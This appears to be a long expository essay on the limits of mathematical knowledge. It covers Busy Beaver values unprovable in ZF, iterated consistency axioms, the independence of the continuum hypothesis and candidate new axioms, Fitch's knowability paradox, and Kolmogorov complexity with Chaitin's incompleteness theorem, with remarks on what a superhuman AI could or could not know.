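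Nobody lowered the bound for almost fourteen months after Wade's result, and then it fell by half within ten days in October 2026. AI systems clearly helped with verification, since people used them to write all three formal proofs. Their role in finding the machines is harder to judge. BusyBeaverWiki credits people with every machine, mentions ChatGPT for two, and does not record who had which ideas. It lists no AI help in finding the 335-state machine, which accounts for 97 of the 217 states saved.

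Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), which would put the true limit at 20 or below. He argued that people had only recently started to optimise these machines, and that machines with five or six states already run into problems like the Collatz conjecture. In June 2025, after the new lower bounds on S(6), he wondered whether the limit might be as low as 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why, he replied that he had no idea but that lowering his estimate seemed right.

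The size of S(6) is weaker evidence of unprovability than it looks, because ZF can prove that any halting machine halts, however long it runs. ZF would fail only if it could not prove that some machine runs forever, and nobody has identified such a machine with only six states. Improving the present method may never find one, because each machine has to contain a description of ZF's axioms and rules. In the comments on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, Nick Drozd, who searches for record-holding machines, guesses that the real limit is about 10 states but says he has no better method. Another reader suspects that a simpler machine exists but that proving it independent of ZF would be harder.

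### Adding axioms without end

Anyone who trusts ZF has reason to trust that it is consistent, and can add this as an axiom. The new system proves that the 215-state machine never halts, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add that as another axiom, and so on. Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent.

Turing studied such sequences of systems in work published in 1939. He proved that for every true Π1 statement, one can set up the stages so that stage ω + 1 proves it. This does not escape incompleteness, as the example of Goldbach's conjecture shows.

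Stage ω has infinitely many axioms, so we need a program to list them. We can choose one that also checks, after each stage it lists, whether another even number is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it adds an axiom stating that G, the system of all the axioms it lists, is consistent. So if Goldbach's conjecture is false, G proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. Therefore, if G is consistent, the conjecture is true. The next stage has the consistency of G as an axiom, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

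If the conjecture is true, the program never adds the extra axiom, and G is the ordinary stage ω. If the conjecture is false, G is inconsistent, and the next stage still proves the conjecture, because an inconsistent system proves everything. The proof therefore supports the conjecture only if we have reason to trust G, and we have no such reason without first knowing that Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample.

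In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result by adding reflection principles instead of consistency statements. Under a reflection principle, if a system proves for each individual number that it has some property, then all numbers have that property. With these stronger axioms and the right choice of programs, every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage, but choosing the programs is the problem, as it was in Turing's result. When a reader asked whether larger ordinals would keep yielding more values of S, Aaronson answered that they would if Turing machines define the ordinals, but that the machines could then "cheat" by encoding the values directly.

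We could prevent such cheating by fixing one standard way of listing the stages in advance. But then a single algorithm could list all the axioms, so the whole sequence would amount to one formal system, which could not prove some truths, including all but finitely many values of S.

A true value of S would be a very strong axiom. Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that Peano arithmetic, given the true value of S(215), could prove that ZF is consistent by following the 215-state machine for that many steps. In practice, mathematicians go beyond ZF by adding axioms about very large infinite sets. For one such system, which adds "subtle cardinals" to ZFC, BusyBeaverWiki lists an upper limit of 493 states, found by Matthew House in February 2026. House also built a 372-state machine for Peano arithmetic that month, but the October machines for ZF have superseded it, because Peano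 arithmetic cannot prove any value of S that ZF cannot. All these figures are upper limits, so they do not show how many more values of S a stronger system can prove.

### Whom incompleteness binds

Each incompleteness result limits a particular formal system, and neither people nor AI systems have to stay within one. A mathematician who believes that ZF is consistent accepts a statement that ZF cannot prove. An AI can do the same, and a superhuman AI might find good reasons to trust axioms that no human has thought of.

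If an algorithm governs all of a reasoner's choices, including which axioms to adopt, another algorithm can list every statement of arithmetic the reasoner will ever accept. If all of these are true, some true Π1 statement is missing from the list. This limit applies to any AI that runs on an ordinary computer. Whether it applies to people depends on whether an algorithm could reproduce human reasoning. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that none could.

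A reasoner that is allowed to change its mind can eventually reach the right belief about whether each Turing machine halts, including the 215-state one, and then keep it. It can do this by assuming that every machine runs forever and correcting itself whenever it sees one halt. But as long as a machine keeps running, the reasoner cannot tell whether its belief is final.

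## The continuum hypothesis and the search for new axioms

Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the continuum hypothesis before anyone showed that ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, so logicians did not construct it to be unprovable.

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same size, because each n pairs with 2n. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers and the real numbers (the points on a line) have different sizes. He later gave a simpler proof, which shows how to construct, from any list of infinite decimals, a decimal that is missing from it. The nth digit of the new decimal is 5, unless the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, in which case it is 6. The new decimal differs from the nth number on the list in the nth digit, so no list contains all the real numbers.

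Set theorists call the size of the set of whole numbers ℵ0 (aleph-zero) and the next larger sizes ℵ1, ℵ2 and so on. A set is countable if it is finite or has size ℵ0. The size of the set of real numbers is called the continuum. The continuum hypothesis is that no size lies between ℵ0 and the continuum, which makes the continuum equal to ℵ1. Cantor could not prove it, and Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

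### Gödel's constructible sets

In 1938 Gödel proved that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. His proof used a collection of sets called L, which *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* (2021) calls a "very lean" model of set theory. L grows in stages, one for each ordinal, and each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from the sets of earlier stages.

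All the axioms of ZFC hold in L. The least obvious case is the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to choose one member from each. In L, every set has a kind of address, made up of its stage, a formula and some earlier sets. These addresses have a fixed order, so one can always choose the member whose address comes first.

The continuum hypothesis also holds in L. Gödel showed that every real number in L appears at a stage numbered by a countable ordinal. There are ℵ1 countable ordinals, and each of these stages has only countably many members, so L contains at most ℵ1 real numbers. If ZFC could refute the continuum hypothesis, the same proof would work inside L, where the hypothesis is true, and ZFC would be inconsistent.

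### Cohen's forcing

In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the continuum hypothesis either. He enlarged a collection of sets instead of starting with a lean one, by a method called forcing. In outline:

1. Start with a countable collection M in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. M contains sets that count as uncountable inside M, because M lacks the pairings that would show otherwise. It therefore has its own ℵ1 and ℵ2, and it is missing most real numbers.
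2. The aim is to add ℵ2 new real numbers, as M counts them. Arbitrary ones will not do, because a single badly chosen real number could encode enough information about M to make an axiom fail.
3. Build the new numbers from finite conditions, each of which fixes finitely many digits of finitely many of them.
4. Consider every requirement that M can describe and that further digits can always satisfy. One is that two particular new numbers differ somewhere, since there is always an unfixed digit at which to make them differ. M is countable, so there is a list of these requirements, and we can meet them one at a time.
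5. Whatever is true in the enlarged collection then follows from some finite condition, and M already contains enough information to work out what follows from each one. Cohen used this to show that the axioms of ZFC still hold.
6. The new sets might have included a pairing between M's ℵ1 and ℵ2, which would have spoiled the result. They do not, because every uncountable family of conditions includes two that are compatible. So there are at least ℵ2 real numbers in the enlarged collection, and the continuum hypothesis fails there.

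The size of the continuum could also be ℵ17 or something much larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains that ZFC places almost no restrictions on it. ZFC does exclude a few values, such as the first size above every ℵn.

### Gödel's own work on independence

Cohen also proved that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the axiom of choice. When Cohen won the Fields Medal in 1966, Gödel said that he had proved this in the 1940s, but he could not reconstruct the proof from his notes. *Gödel's Notre Dame Course* (2016) mentions an unfinished proof, so scholars already had some reason to take the claim seriously.

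More evidence came in 2026 from 16 notebooks that Gödel filled in the early 1940s, writing much of the text in an obsolete German shorthand. Jan von Plato, a logician at the University of Helsinki, has led a study of them since 2017. elDiarioAR's *La IA revela los descubrimientos ocultos en los cuadernos del hombre* reports that his team was getting through the mathematics at about a page a week. In September he gave Claude his transcriptions of the 1,009 pages and six of his own books on Gödel. Within days he had a 650-page explanation, which he then had to check page by page. According to UA.News' *AI helped uncover hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel’s notes*, Claude identified 663 theorems that Gödel had proved, sketched or at least had an idea of how to prove. Checking in Coq confirmed about 400 as stated. About 200 needed clearer wording or extra assumptions, and about 50 were false.

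Gödel's notebooks contain most of a proof that the axiom of choice is independent. "He was just one step away," von Plato said (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). Gödel got one definition wrong, though he had written down the right one two years earlier. Coq can verify that the reconstructed proof is correct, but not that it was Gödel's, because an AI model trained on sixty years of later set theory could easily fill a gap that Gödel had not noticed. Joel David Hamkins, a logician at Notre Dame who had not seen the reconstruction, told reporters that historians still had to separate Gödel's contribution from the AI's. The reported near-proof concerns the axiom of choice, so it does not show that Gödel was close to Cohen's result about the continuum.

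### Why independence does not give the answer

If a sound system with basic arithmetic cannot settle a Π1 statement, the statement must be true. This inference does not work for the continuum hypothesis, because a counterexample would be a set of real numbers with a size between ℵ0 and the continuum, which no computer could recognise.

Computation cannot provide indirect evidence either. L has the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, and forcing does not add any, so ZFC proves the same statements about whole numbers with the continuum hypothesis, with its negation, or with neither. The hypothesis and its negation therefore never lead to different provable predictions about what a computer will do.

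Gödel hoped that stronger axioms would settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1947 he proposed large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets far larger than any that ZFC can prove to exist. These axioms have new consequences for whole numbers, including the consistency of ZFC, and they settled many questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. But in 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that these axioms leave the continuum hypothesis undecided. Forcing over a universe with a measurable cardinal, one of the best-studied large cardinals, can make the hypothesis true or false. Both constructions use far fewer conditions than the size of the cardinal, too few to stop it from being measurable. Similar arguments work for the other standard large cardinal axioms.

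Large cardinal axioms do settle the hypothesis for sets of real numbers that have a reasonably explicit definition. ZFC already proves that no closed set has a size strictly between that of the integers and that of the continuum, and with large cardinals the same holds for a vast class of more complicated sets. This is poor evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, because the proofs show that each uncountable set in the class contains a particularly regular copy of the continuum (a "perfect" subset), and the axiom of choice implies that some uncountable sets do not. Donald Martin also pointed out that one definable counterexample would refute the continuum hypothesis, but no amount of success with definable sets could prove it.

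### Reasons for accepting an axiom

Nobody proves an axiom from more basic ones, so mathematicians need some other reason to accept it. In 1947 Gödel described two kinds of reason. An axiom may turn out to be part of what we mean by "set", or it may be fruitful, giving shorter proofs, powerful methods and consequences that people can check independently. Philosophers now call these intrinsic and extrinsic reasons. Gödel suspected that the continuum hypothesis was false, because some of its consequences seemed implausible to him.

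In 1986 Chris Freiling gave an intuitive argument against the continuum hypothesis. Suppose we assign a countable set of real numbers to each real number and throw two darts at a line. A countable set is so sparse that the second dart should miss the set assigned to the first dart's number. The order of the throws should not matter, so the first dart should also miss the second's set. There should therefore always be two numbers, neither of which is in the other's set. But if the continuum is ℵ1, as the hypothesis states, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it, and assign to each number the set of those before it. Of any two numbers, the earlier is then in the later one's set, so Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false. The weak point is the claim that the order of the throws does not matter, which assumes that the chance of one dart landing in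 the other's set is well defined. Here it is not, and anyone who accepts the axiom of choice already has to accept that some sets have no well-defined probability.

In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) uses an imaginary history to give an extrinsic argument for the hypothesis. Early calculus used infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, without explaining what they were. In Hamkins's history, Leibniz and Newton place them in a second number system, the hyperreals, which fills every gap that a countable list of numbers can describe and obeys the same laws as the real numbers. Abraham Robinson actually showed in the 1960s that calculus can rest on such a system. The imagined mathematicians of around 1900 want to prove that there is only one such system, as real mathematicians did for the real numbers.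 ZFC with the continuum hypothesis proves that there is a unique smallest one, but if the hypothesis is false, there are several different ones of the same smallest size. The imagined mathematicians would therefore have had as good a reason to adopt the hypothesis as an axiom as real mathematicians had for adopting the axioms of ZFC.

Hamkins concedes that ZFC alone can pick out one hyperreal system that fits inside all the others, so the imaginary mathematicians could have settled on that one instead. He also grants that the argument is less compelling in the actual world, where mathematicians came to base calculus on limits and infinitesimals became optional. But the story shows that extrinsic support depends partly on which mathematics people happened to develop first. The philosopher Penelope Maddy, whom Hamkins quotes, made a related point in 1988 when she called the standard list of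 axioms "an historical accident". This dependence on history matters less if an axiom also has support from unrelated parts of mathematics.

### Three candidate axioms

V = L is the statement that every set is in Gödel's L. It is fruitful, since it implies the continuum hypothesis and settles many other questions. But in 1961 Dana Scott proved that V = L rules out measurable cardinals. Most set theorists reject V = L for this reason, and Maddy argues that a theory meant to be the foundation of all mathematics should not restrict which sets there are.

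Forcing axioms express nearly the opposite idea, that the universe already contains many of the objects that forcing could add. Cohen's construction met a countable list of requirements. A forcing axiom states that, for many kinds of conditions and any ℵ1 requirements we choose, some object already meets them all. Such an axiom refutes the continuum hypothesis. If there were only ℵ1 real numbers, we could require a real number to differ from each of them, and the axiom would provide a real number that differs from every real number.

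Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced the strongest axiom of this type, Martin's Maximum, in the 1980s. It implies that the continuum is ℵ2. W. Hugh Woodin later proposed an axiom, (*), that also gives ℵ2 but has a different motivation, and for many years nobody knew how the two were related. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a slightly strengthened Martin's Maximum implies (*). This is probably the best extrinsic evidence that the continuum is ℵ2, because it connects two different ideas about what a rich universe of sets looks like. The evidence would be stronger if both axioms had not grown out of the study of forcing.

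Woodin once argued that the continuum hypothesis is false, but he now argues that it is true. His case rests on an axiom called V = Ultimate L, which implies the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists have built larger relatives of L that contain measurable cardinals and some stronger ones, going up one level at a time. Woodin found that if they reached the supercompact cardinals, the resulting model would also contain all the larger cardinals then known. Roughly, the Ultimate-L Conjecture is that ZFC with a strong enough large cardinal proves that such a model exists. If the conjecture is true, V = Ultimate L would have the advantages of V = L without giving up large cardinals.

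*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024) poses the main new threat to this programme. HOD is the collection of sets that can be defined using only ordinals, and whose members, members of members and so on can be too. All earlier large cardinals that are compatible with the axiom of choice are also compatible with every set being in HOD. The paper introduces "exacting" cardinals, whose existence implies that some sets are outside HOD. V = Ultimate L implies that every set is in HOD, so it is false if exacting cardinals exist. The paper also proves that the Ultimate-L Conjecture is false if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one (another very large kind).

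Exacting cardinals are consistent with ZFC if I0 is. Set theorists have studied I0, an axiom near the top of the usual hierarchy, since 1984. The evidence that exacting cardinals are consistent together with extendible cardinals is weaker. Aguilera and colleagues derive this from the assumption that certain axioms contradicting the axiom of choice are consistent, and there is no consensus that they are. So Woodin's programme is in doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

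The same work concerns Woodin's HOD Conjecture, the claim that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that HOD is, in a precise sense, close to the whole universe. The conjecture is only about what a formal system proves, so it is equivalent to the statement that a particular program halts. If it is true, it can be proved, but showing that it is false requires assuming that some stronger system is consistent.

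### Whether the question has an answer

Gödel and Woodin hold that there is one universe of sets, in which the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that its independence from ZFC shows only that our axioms are incomplete. On this view, a superhuman AI might find the answer, but only by finding a better axiom, since ZFC cannot settle the question and calculation provides no evidence. The AI could also make progress on the HOD Conjecture. People could check any proof by computer, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the reasons for a new axiom were good.

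An AI's certainty about the continuum hypothesis would not be enough to settle it. Hamkins cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who points out that mathematicians could not learn whether the hypothesis is true by tossing a coin and adopting the result as an axiom. Hamkins also cites Sharon Berry's imaginary creatures, who find Fermat's last theorem immediately obvious. If an AI found the continuum hypothesis obvious in that way, we would need some reason to think that what it finds obvious about sets is reliably true.

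Hamkins believes that there are many universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. In his view, our detailed knowledge of how it behaves across these universes already answers the question. He argues that no new axiom settling the hypothesis could persuade everyone, because set theorists have worked in both kinds of universe and found nothing wrong with either. He compares an axiom that excluded one kind to a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists, when we have already been to Manhattan.

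One objection is that logicians also know of models of ZFC in which the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" is true, and few of them conclude that the consistency of ZFC has no definite answer. But those models contain extra, infinitely large "whole numbers", which is a reason to think that their whole numbers are not the real ones. The models that Gödel and Cohen used to show that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC need not have this defect.

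If Hamkins is right, a superhuman mathematician could only map the set-theoretic universes in more detail, and knowing them better would make it harder to dismiss any. But in a history Hamkins imagines, mathematicians adopt the continuum hypothesis before they discover forcing, and then regard universes where it fails as curiosities. An AI that learned set theory in a different order might do the same, but a pluralist would attribute its conviction to its history.

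Solomon Feferman argued that the continuum hypothesis is not a definite question, because the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is too vague. He proposed testing this with a formal system that does not assume that every statement about such sets is either true or false. He conjectured that the system could not prove "the continuum hypothesis is either true or false", and Michael Rathjen proved this conjecture in 2016. The result shows that Feferman's position is coherent, but it will not persuade many opponents, because they accept the assumption that the system leaves out. If Feferman was right, even a superhuman AI could not settle the hypothesis, because it has no answer. The AI could still work on the HOD Conjecture and the consistency of exacting cardinals, because both can be expressed as statements about whole numbers, which Feferman regarded as definite.

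## Whether every truth could be known: Fitch's paradox

If Feferman was right, nobody can know whether the continuum hypothesis is true because the question has no answer. Some philosophers hold, far more generally, that any question nobody could ever answer has no answer. They accept the knowability principle, the claim that for every truth, it is possible for somebody to know it at some time. In symbols, the principle is p → ◇Kp for every statement p, where K means "somebody knows at some time that" and ◇ means "it is possible that".

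The principle appeals to people who explain truth or meaning through evidence. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) include the logical positivists, who tied the meaning of a sentence to how one could verify it, and Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that truth is what inquirers would agree on in the end. Michael Dummett, the principle's best-known recent defender, argued that people learn what a sentence means by learning what would justify asserting it, so it is unclear how they could conceive of a truth beyond all possible evidence. These views allow for many truths that nobody discovers, as long as somebody could have.

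In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that the knowability principle, which holds that every truth could be known, implies that every truth is already known. He learned of the proof from an anonymous referee's report of 1945. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno discovered in 2005 that the referee was Alonzo Church. Fitch was working on a theory of value and apparently saw nothing paradoxical in the result. In 1976 W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it and used it to argue against the principle.

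### The proof

Suppose that nobody counted the hairs on Tom's head at noon on 1 May 1900, and that no evidence of the number survives. The number was either even or odd. Say it was even, and let p be the statement that the number was even. Then the statement F, "p, and nobody ever knows that p", is also true.

1. Suppose that somebody at some time knows F.
2. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them. So somebody knows that p, and somebody knows that nobody ever knows that p.
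3. People can know only what is true. So nobody ever knows that p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false. Nobody ever knows F.
5. The argument so far used only logic and the two rules about knowledge, with no facts about Tom. Whatever we can prove in this way is necessarily true, so it is necessary that nobody knows F.
6. If something is necessarily false, it is not possible. So it is not possible for anybody to know F.
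7. According to the knowability principle, if F is true, somebody could know it. Step 6 rules this out, so F is false. The same holds for any other statement in place of p, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
8. Therefore, for every truth, somebody at some time knows it.

Someone could have known p, since a patient friend could have counted Tom's hairs and found that the number was even. But F is unknowable, because it would have been false if anyone had found that out. Nobody can know that F is an example of an unknowable truth, either. We can be confident that either "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" or "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true, but nobody will ever know which.

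Weakening the rules about knowledge does little to avoid the paradox. Robert Nozick denied the rule in step 2, but Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago found versions of the proof that don't use it. Similar paradoxes arise for rational belief, even though rational beliefs can be false.

### Restricting the principle

Dorothy Edgington argued in 1985 that the situation in which somebody knows something can differ from the situation she knows about. A person whose tooth is still in place can know that she would be in pain if a dentist pulled it. Edgington's version of the principle is that if something is true in the actual situation, then in some possible situation somebody knows that it is true in the actual one. Tom's friend, having counted, might think, "If I had not done this, the number would still have been even, and nobody would ever have known." She would then know something about a situation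 in which nobody counts.

Williamson objected that the friend cannot single out our situation, because her word "actual" refers to her own situation, nothing in ours can affect her, and the situations in which nobody counts differ from one another in endless other ways. Edgington (2010) defends her view against him in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth*, arguing for such knowledge in cases where the possible knower shares the relevant history with the actual world, as the friend does until she starts counting. Julian Schlöder has also tried to vindicate the proposal by basing it on possible courses of inquiry. But even if the proposal succeeds, the only people who know about our situation do not exist in it, so nobody in the actual world could know F.

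Neil Tennant proposed a smaller change in 1997, restricting the principle to statements that somebody could know without contradiction. This excludes F, but Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained that the only reason for the restriction was to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that the restricted principle still captures the two sides' disagreement over whether some truths lie beyond all evidence because of their subject matter. His reply seems right, since Fitch's proof gives no example of such a truth.

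Williamson raised a more technical problem. Suppose there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let n be the number of books now on his desk. Consider the statement "there is a fragment there, and if anybody ever knows that, n is even". Logicians usually count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false, so the whole statement is true. If the restricted principle applies to it, somebody could know it. In that case somebody would know about the pottery, so n would be even. But n is a fixed number, so if it could be even, it is. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" proves that n is also odd.

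Tennant answered that one of the two arguments relies on a statement like "13 is even", which is false as a matter of logic. Nobody could know the corresponding statement about the pottery without contradiction, so the restriction excludes it. This answer works for even and odd numbers, which are easy to check, but we could replace "n is even" with "ZF is inconsistent". If ZF is consistent, it cannot refute this claim, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so a test for contradictions that uses only ZF would not exclude the new statement. The restricted principle would then imply that ZF really is inconsistent. To avoid this, Tennant has to exclude some statements that cannot be proved contradictory in ZF, and the same problem arises for any stronger formal system.

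In 2001 Dummett restricted the principle to basic statements and defined the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts. The restriction excludes F, but also compound statements that anybody can know, such as "it is cold and it is raining".

Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, limits "every truth" to statements that a finite thinker can hold in mind as candidates for knowledge. Joining two such statements with "and" need not produce another, so step 7 cannot apply the principle to F. Fan supports this with a three-situation model in which the principle holds although there is an unknown truth. But one of Fan's own examples of a candidate for knowledge is a claim about a past event that left no trace, which nobody could ever establish. If such an event happened, the principle is false even on Fan's reading.

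### The intuitionist reply

Williamson suggested in 1982 that people who hold that all truths are knowable have another way out, rejecting classical logic, and he mentions it again in *On knowledge of the unknowable* (1987). Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians use because they require a proof for every claim of truth, does not let us infer a statement from the denial of its denial, so step 7 is still valid but step 8 is not. All that follows is that if p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. Dummett accepted this as the best statement of his own view.

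The reply is reasonable for mathematics, if mathematical truth consists in having a proof. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) goes further and accepts that if a statement is true, it is known. This claim is harmless on an intuitionist reading, because asserting a statement already means claiming to have a proof of it, and anyone with a proof has knowledge.

It is much less reasonable for Tom's hair. If no truth stays unknown for ever, then whatever nobody ever knows is false. Nobody ever knows that the number of hairs was even, so it was not even. Nobody ever knows that it was not even, so it was not not even, which is a contradiction. Philip Percival pointed out in 1990 that intuitionists must therefore deny that there is any statement whose truth or falsity nobody ever knows. They can still consistently say that not every statement gets settled, as long as they never claim that a particular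 one goes unsettled for ever. But it looks like a plain fact that nobody ever finds out whether Tom had an even number of hairs, and the number did not depend on whether anyone counted.

### Rejecting the principle

Williamson rejects the knowability principle. He calls Fitch's result an "embarrassment" to certain philosophical theories, whose proponents had overlooked a simple counterexample, but he sees no conflict between the result and common sense. Rejecting the principle is the simplest response. The restricted versions concede much of the point, because they avoid the proof by dropping the requirement that anybody here could know F.

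Kvanvig, Brogaard and Salerno think this leaves a puzzle. "Somebody could open each of these locks" is a weaker claim than "somebody does open each of them", so it is odd that a few lines of logic can take us from "every truth could be known" to "every truth is known". One explanation is that opening a lock does not change which locks there are, whereas learning something changes the truth about who knows what.

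Some philosophers also dispute the assumptions behind the proof. In *Unknowable Truths*, Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) restate Church's argument in the logic he favoured and judge it "less than decisive". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also offer two new arguments against the principle that every truth could be known, and they think these arguments do work in that logic.

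### When learning a sentence makes it false

In *What One May Come to Know* (2004), the logician Johan van Benthem studies the paradox using dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge changes when people receive information. This logic represents what a person knows by the set of situations she cannot rule out. A true announcement removes from this set the situations in which it is false.

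Suppose Bob has had his hairs counted and the number is even, but Ann cannot rule out that it is odd. Bob tells her, "The number is even, and you don't know that." His sentence is true when he says it, but Ann now knows from it that the number is even, so it has become false.

Ann can later know that the sentence was true when Bob said it. Van Benthem (2006) writes in *Actions That Make Us Know* that every truth about the present can later be known as having been true then. This does not help with F, because F is about all times. To know F later, someone would have to know both p and that nobody ever knows p, which is impossible.

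Sentences that become false when people hear them can still be useful. In a well-known puzzle, two of three children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see only the others' faces. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether any of them knows if she is muddy. All three truthfully say no. Each muddy child then reasons that if she were clean, the other muddy child would have seen two clean faces and known at once. Both muddy children now know they are muddy, but only because they heard that nobody knew.

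Van Benthem also shows that Tennant's restriction is too weak. Take the statement "either the number is even and Ann does not know it, or Ann knows that it is odd". Ann could know this without contradiction, because if the number were odd and she learned this, she would know the statement to be true. But suppose the number is even and Ann does not know it. The statement is then true, but no true announcement can let her know it. If she learns that the number is even, the statement becomes false. If she does not, she cannot rule out that the number is odd without her knowing it, in which case the statement would be false. So a person may be unable to learn a truth in her present situation, even though she could have known it in another.

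### Closed to Ann, open to Bob

Fitch's proof does not specify who knows a truth or when. A thesis, *Frederic Fitch and epistemic blindspotting* (1990), adds both. If we replace "somebody" with "Ann" throughout, the proof shows that Ann cannot know "p, and Ann never knows that p". But Bob can know it if he knows p and outlives her. Similarly, a Gödel sentence is unprovable in one formal system but provable in another.

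A group of people can face the same limit, though somebody outside the group may not. Suppose there are truths p and q such that Ann never knows p and Bob never knows q. Then neither of them can know "p, and Ann never knows that p; and q, and Bob never knows that q", because Ann cannot know the first half and Bob cannot know the second. Carol can know all of it. The same construction works for any finite group. It resembles a result of Lloyd Humberstone's that Fan also discusses, which says that if each truth is known to at least one member of a finite group, then some single member knows every truth. Otherwise, for each member we could choose a truth they don't know, and nobody in the group would know the conjunction of those truths.

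In an example from van Benthem, the village well is poisoned and all the villagers believe that it is not. No villager can know these two facts together, because she would have to believe both that the well is poisoned and that it is not. A visitor can easily know them. Van Benthem points out that we can consistently add to any situation a new, perfectly informed knower who knows whatever was true of the others. Only a statement like F, which is about every knower at every time, is unknowable to the newcomer too, because F is false if she knows p.

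A superhuman AI could therefore know "p, and no human ever knows that p", which no human could know. People could know some truths of the form "p, and this AI never knows that p", and some tasks that defeat one particular AI system work the same way. But no amount of intelligence would let the AI know F, since the proof does not assume that the knower is slow or forgetful. If the AI discovered p, F would be false, so the AI still could not know it. As long as there is some truth that no one ever knows, there is a true statement like F that no one could know.

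These unknowable truths are all partly about ignorance, and the proof gives no reason to think that the truths they are built from are unknowable. If the Antihydra machine never halts and nobody ever knows it, then "Antihydra never halts, and nobody ever knows that" is a truth that nobody could know, though somebody might still have been able to prove that Antihydra never halts. Fitch's argument applies equally to questions that nobody could answer and to questions that nobody bothered to ask, such as how many hairs are on Tom's head.

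## Incompressible data and irreducible processes

Anyone can know the results of a million coin tosses by writing them down, but almost certainly nobody can describe them more briefly than by listing them. When a computer applies a simple rule a million times, the rule is a very short description of all the results, but there may be no way to reach the last one without computing all the others.

### The shortest program

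The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. A string that repeats "01" a thousand times has 2,000 digits, but a one-line program prints it. For a typical string of coin tosses, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it.

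K(s) depends on the programming language, but its values in two languages never differ by more than a constant, however long s is. A program in one language also works in the other if we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare choosing a language to choosing the zero of a thermometer.

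Counting proves that most strings are incompressible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2¹⁰ (1,024) of the 1,000-bit strings can be produced by a program that short. By the same argument, at any length, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

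A language can give any chosen string a one-bit name, but only if the string is built into the language. Because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, no language can give most long strings much shorter descriptions, even if it refers to an oracle for the halting problem. This limit is therefore logical and applies to any kind of knower.

### Why no algorithm can measure complexity

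Suppose a program C could compute K(s) for every string s, and suppose C is 50,000 bits long. We could then write a program B that goes through all strings in order of length, uses C to measure each one, and prints the first whose complexity is above 100,000. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have 100,000 bits or fewer. But B consists of C and a few extra lines, so it is perhaps 51,000 bits long, and it prints a string that no program under 100,000 bits can print. If C is longer, we can replace 100,000 with a number that exceeds the length of B, since writing a larger number adds only a few digits to the program. The contradiction therefore arises for any C, so no such program exists. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, in which the eleven-word phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" itself describes that number.

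Upper bounds on K(s) are easy to find. A computer can run all programs shorter than s side by side and note each one that stops and outputs s. The 2008 paper *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* points out that this procedure reaches the true value after finitely many steps, but nobody can bound how many. Some shorter programs will still be running, and one of them may yet stop and output s. A file-compression program can also show that a file has a shorter description, but its failure to shrink the file does not show that there is none.

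### Chaitin's theorem

In the early 1970s, Chaitin published a version of the incompleteness theorem based on complexity. For every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L. L need not be much larger than the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems.

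The proof replaces C with a search through theorems. A program lists what the system proves until it finds a statement of the form "K(s) is greater than L", and then prints s. L is slightly larger than the length of this program. If the system proved such a statement, the program would print s, so K(s) would be less than L and the statement would be false. A sound system therefore proves no such statement. Consistency alone is enough, because the program's run would be finite, so the system could also prove that the program prints s, which contradicts the statement.

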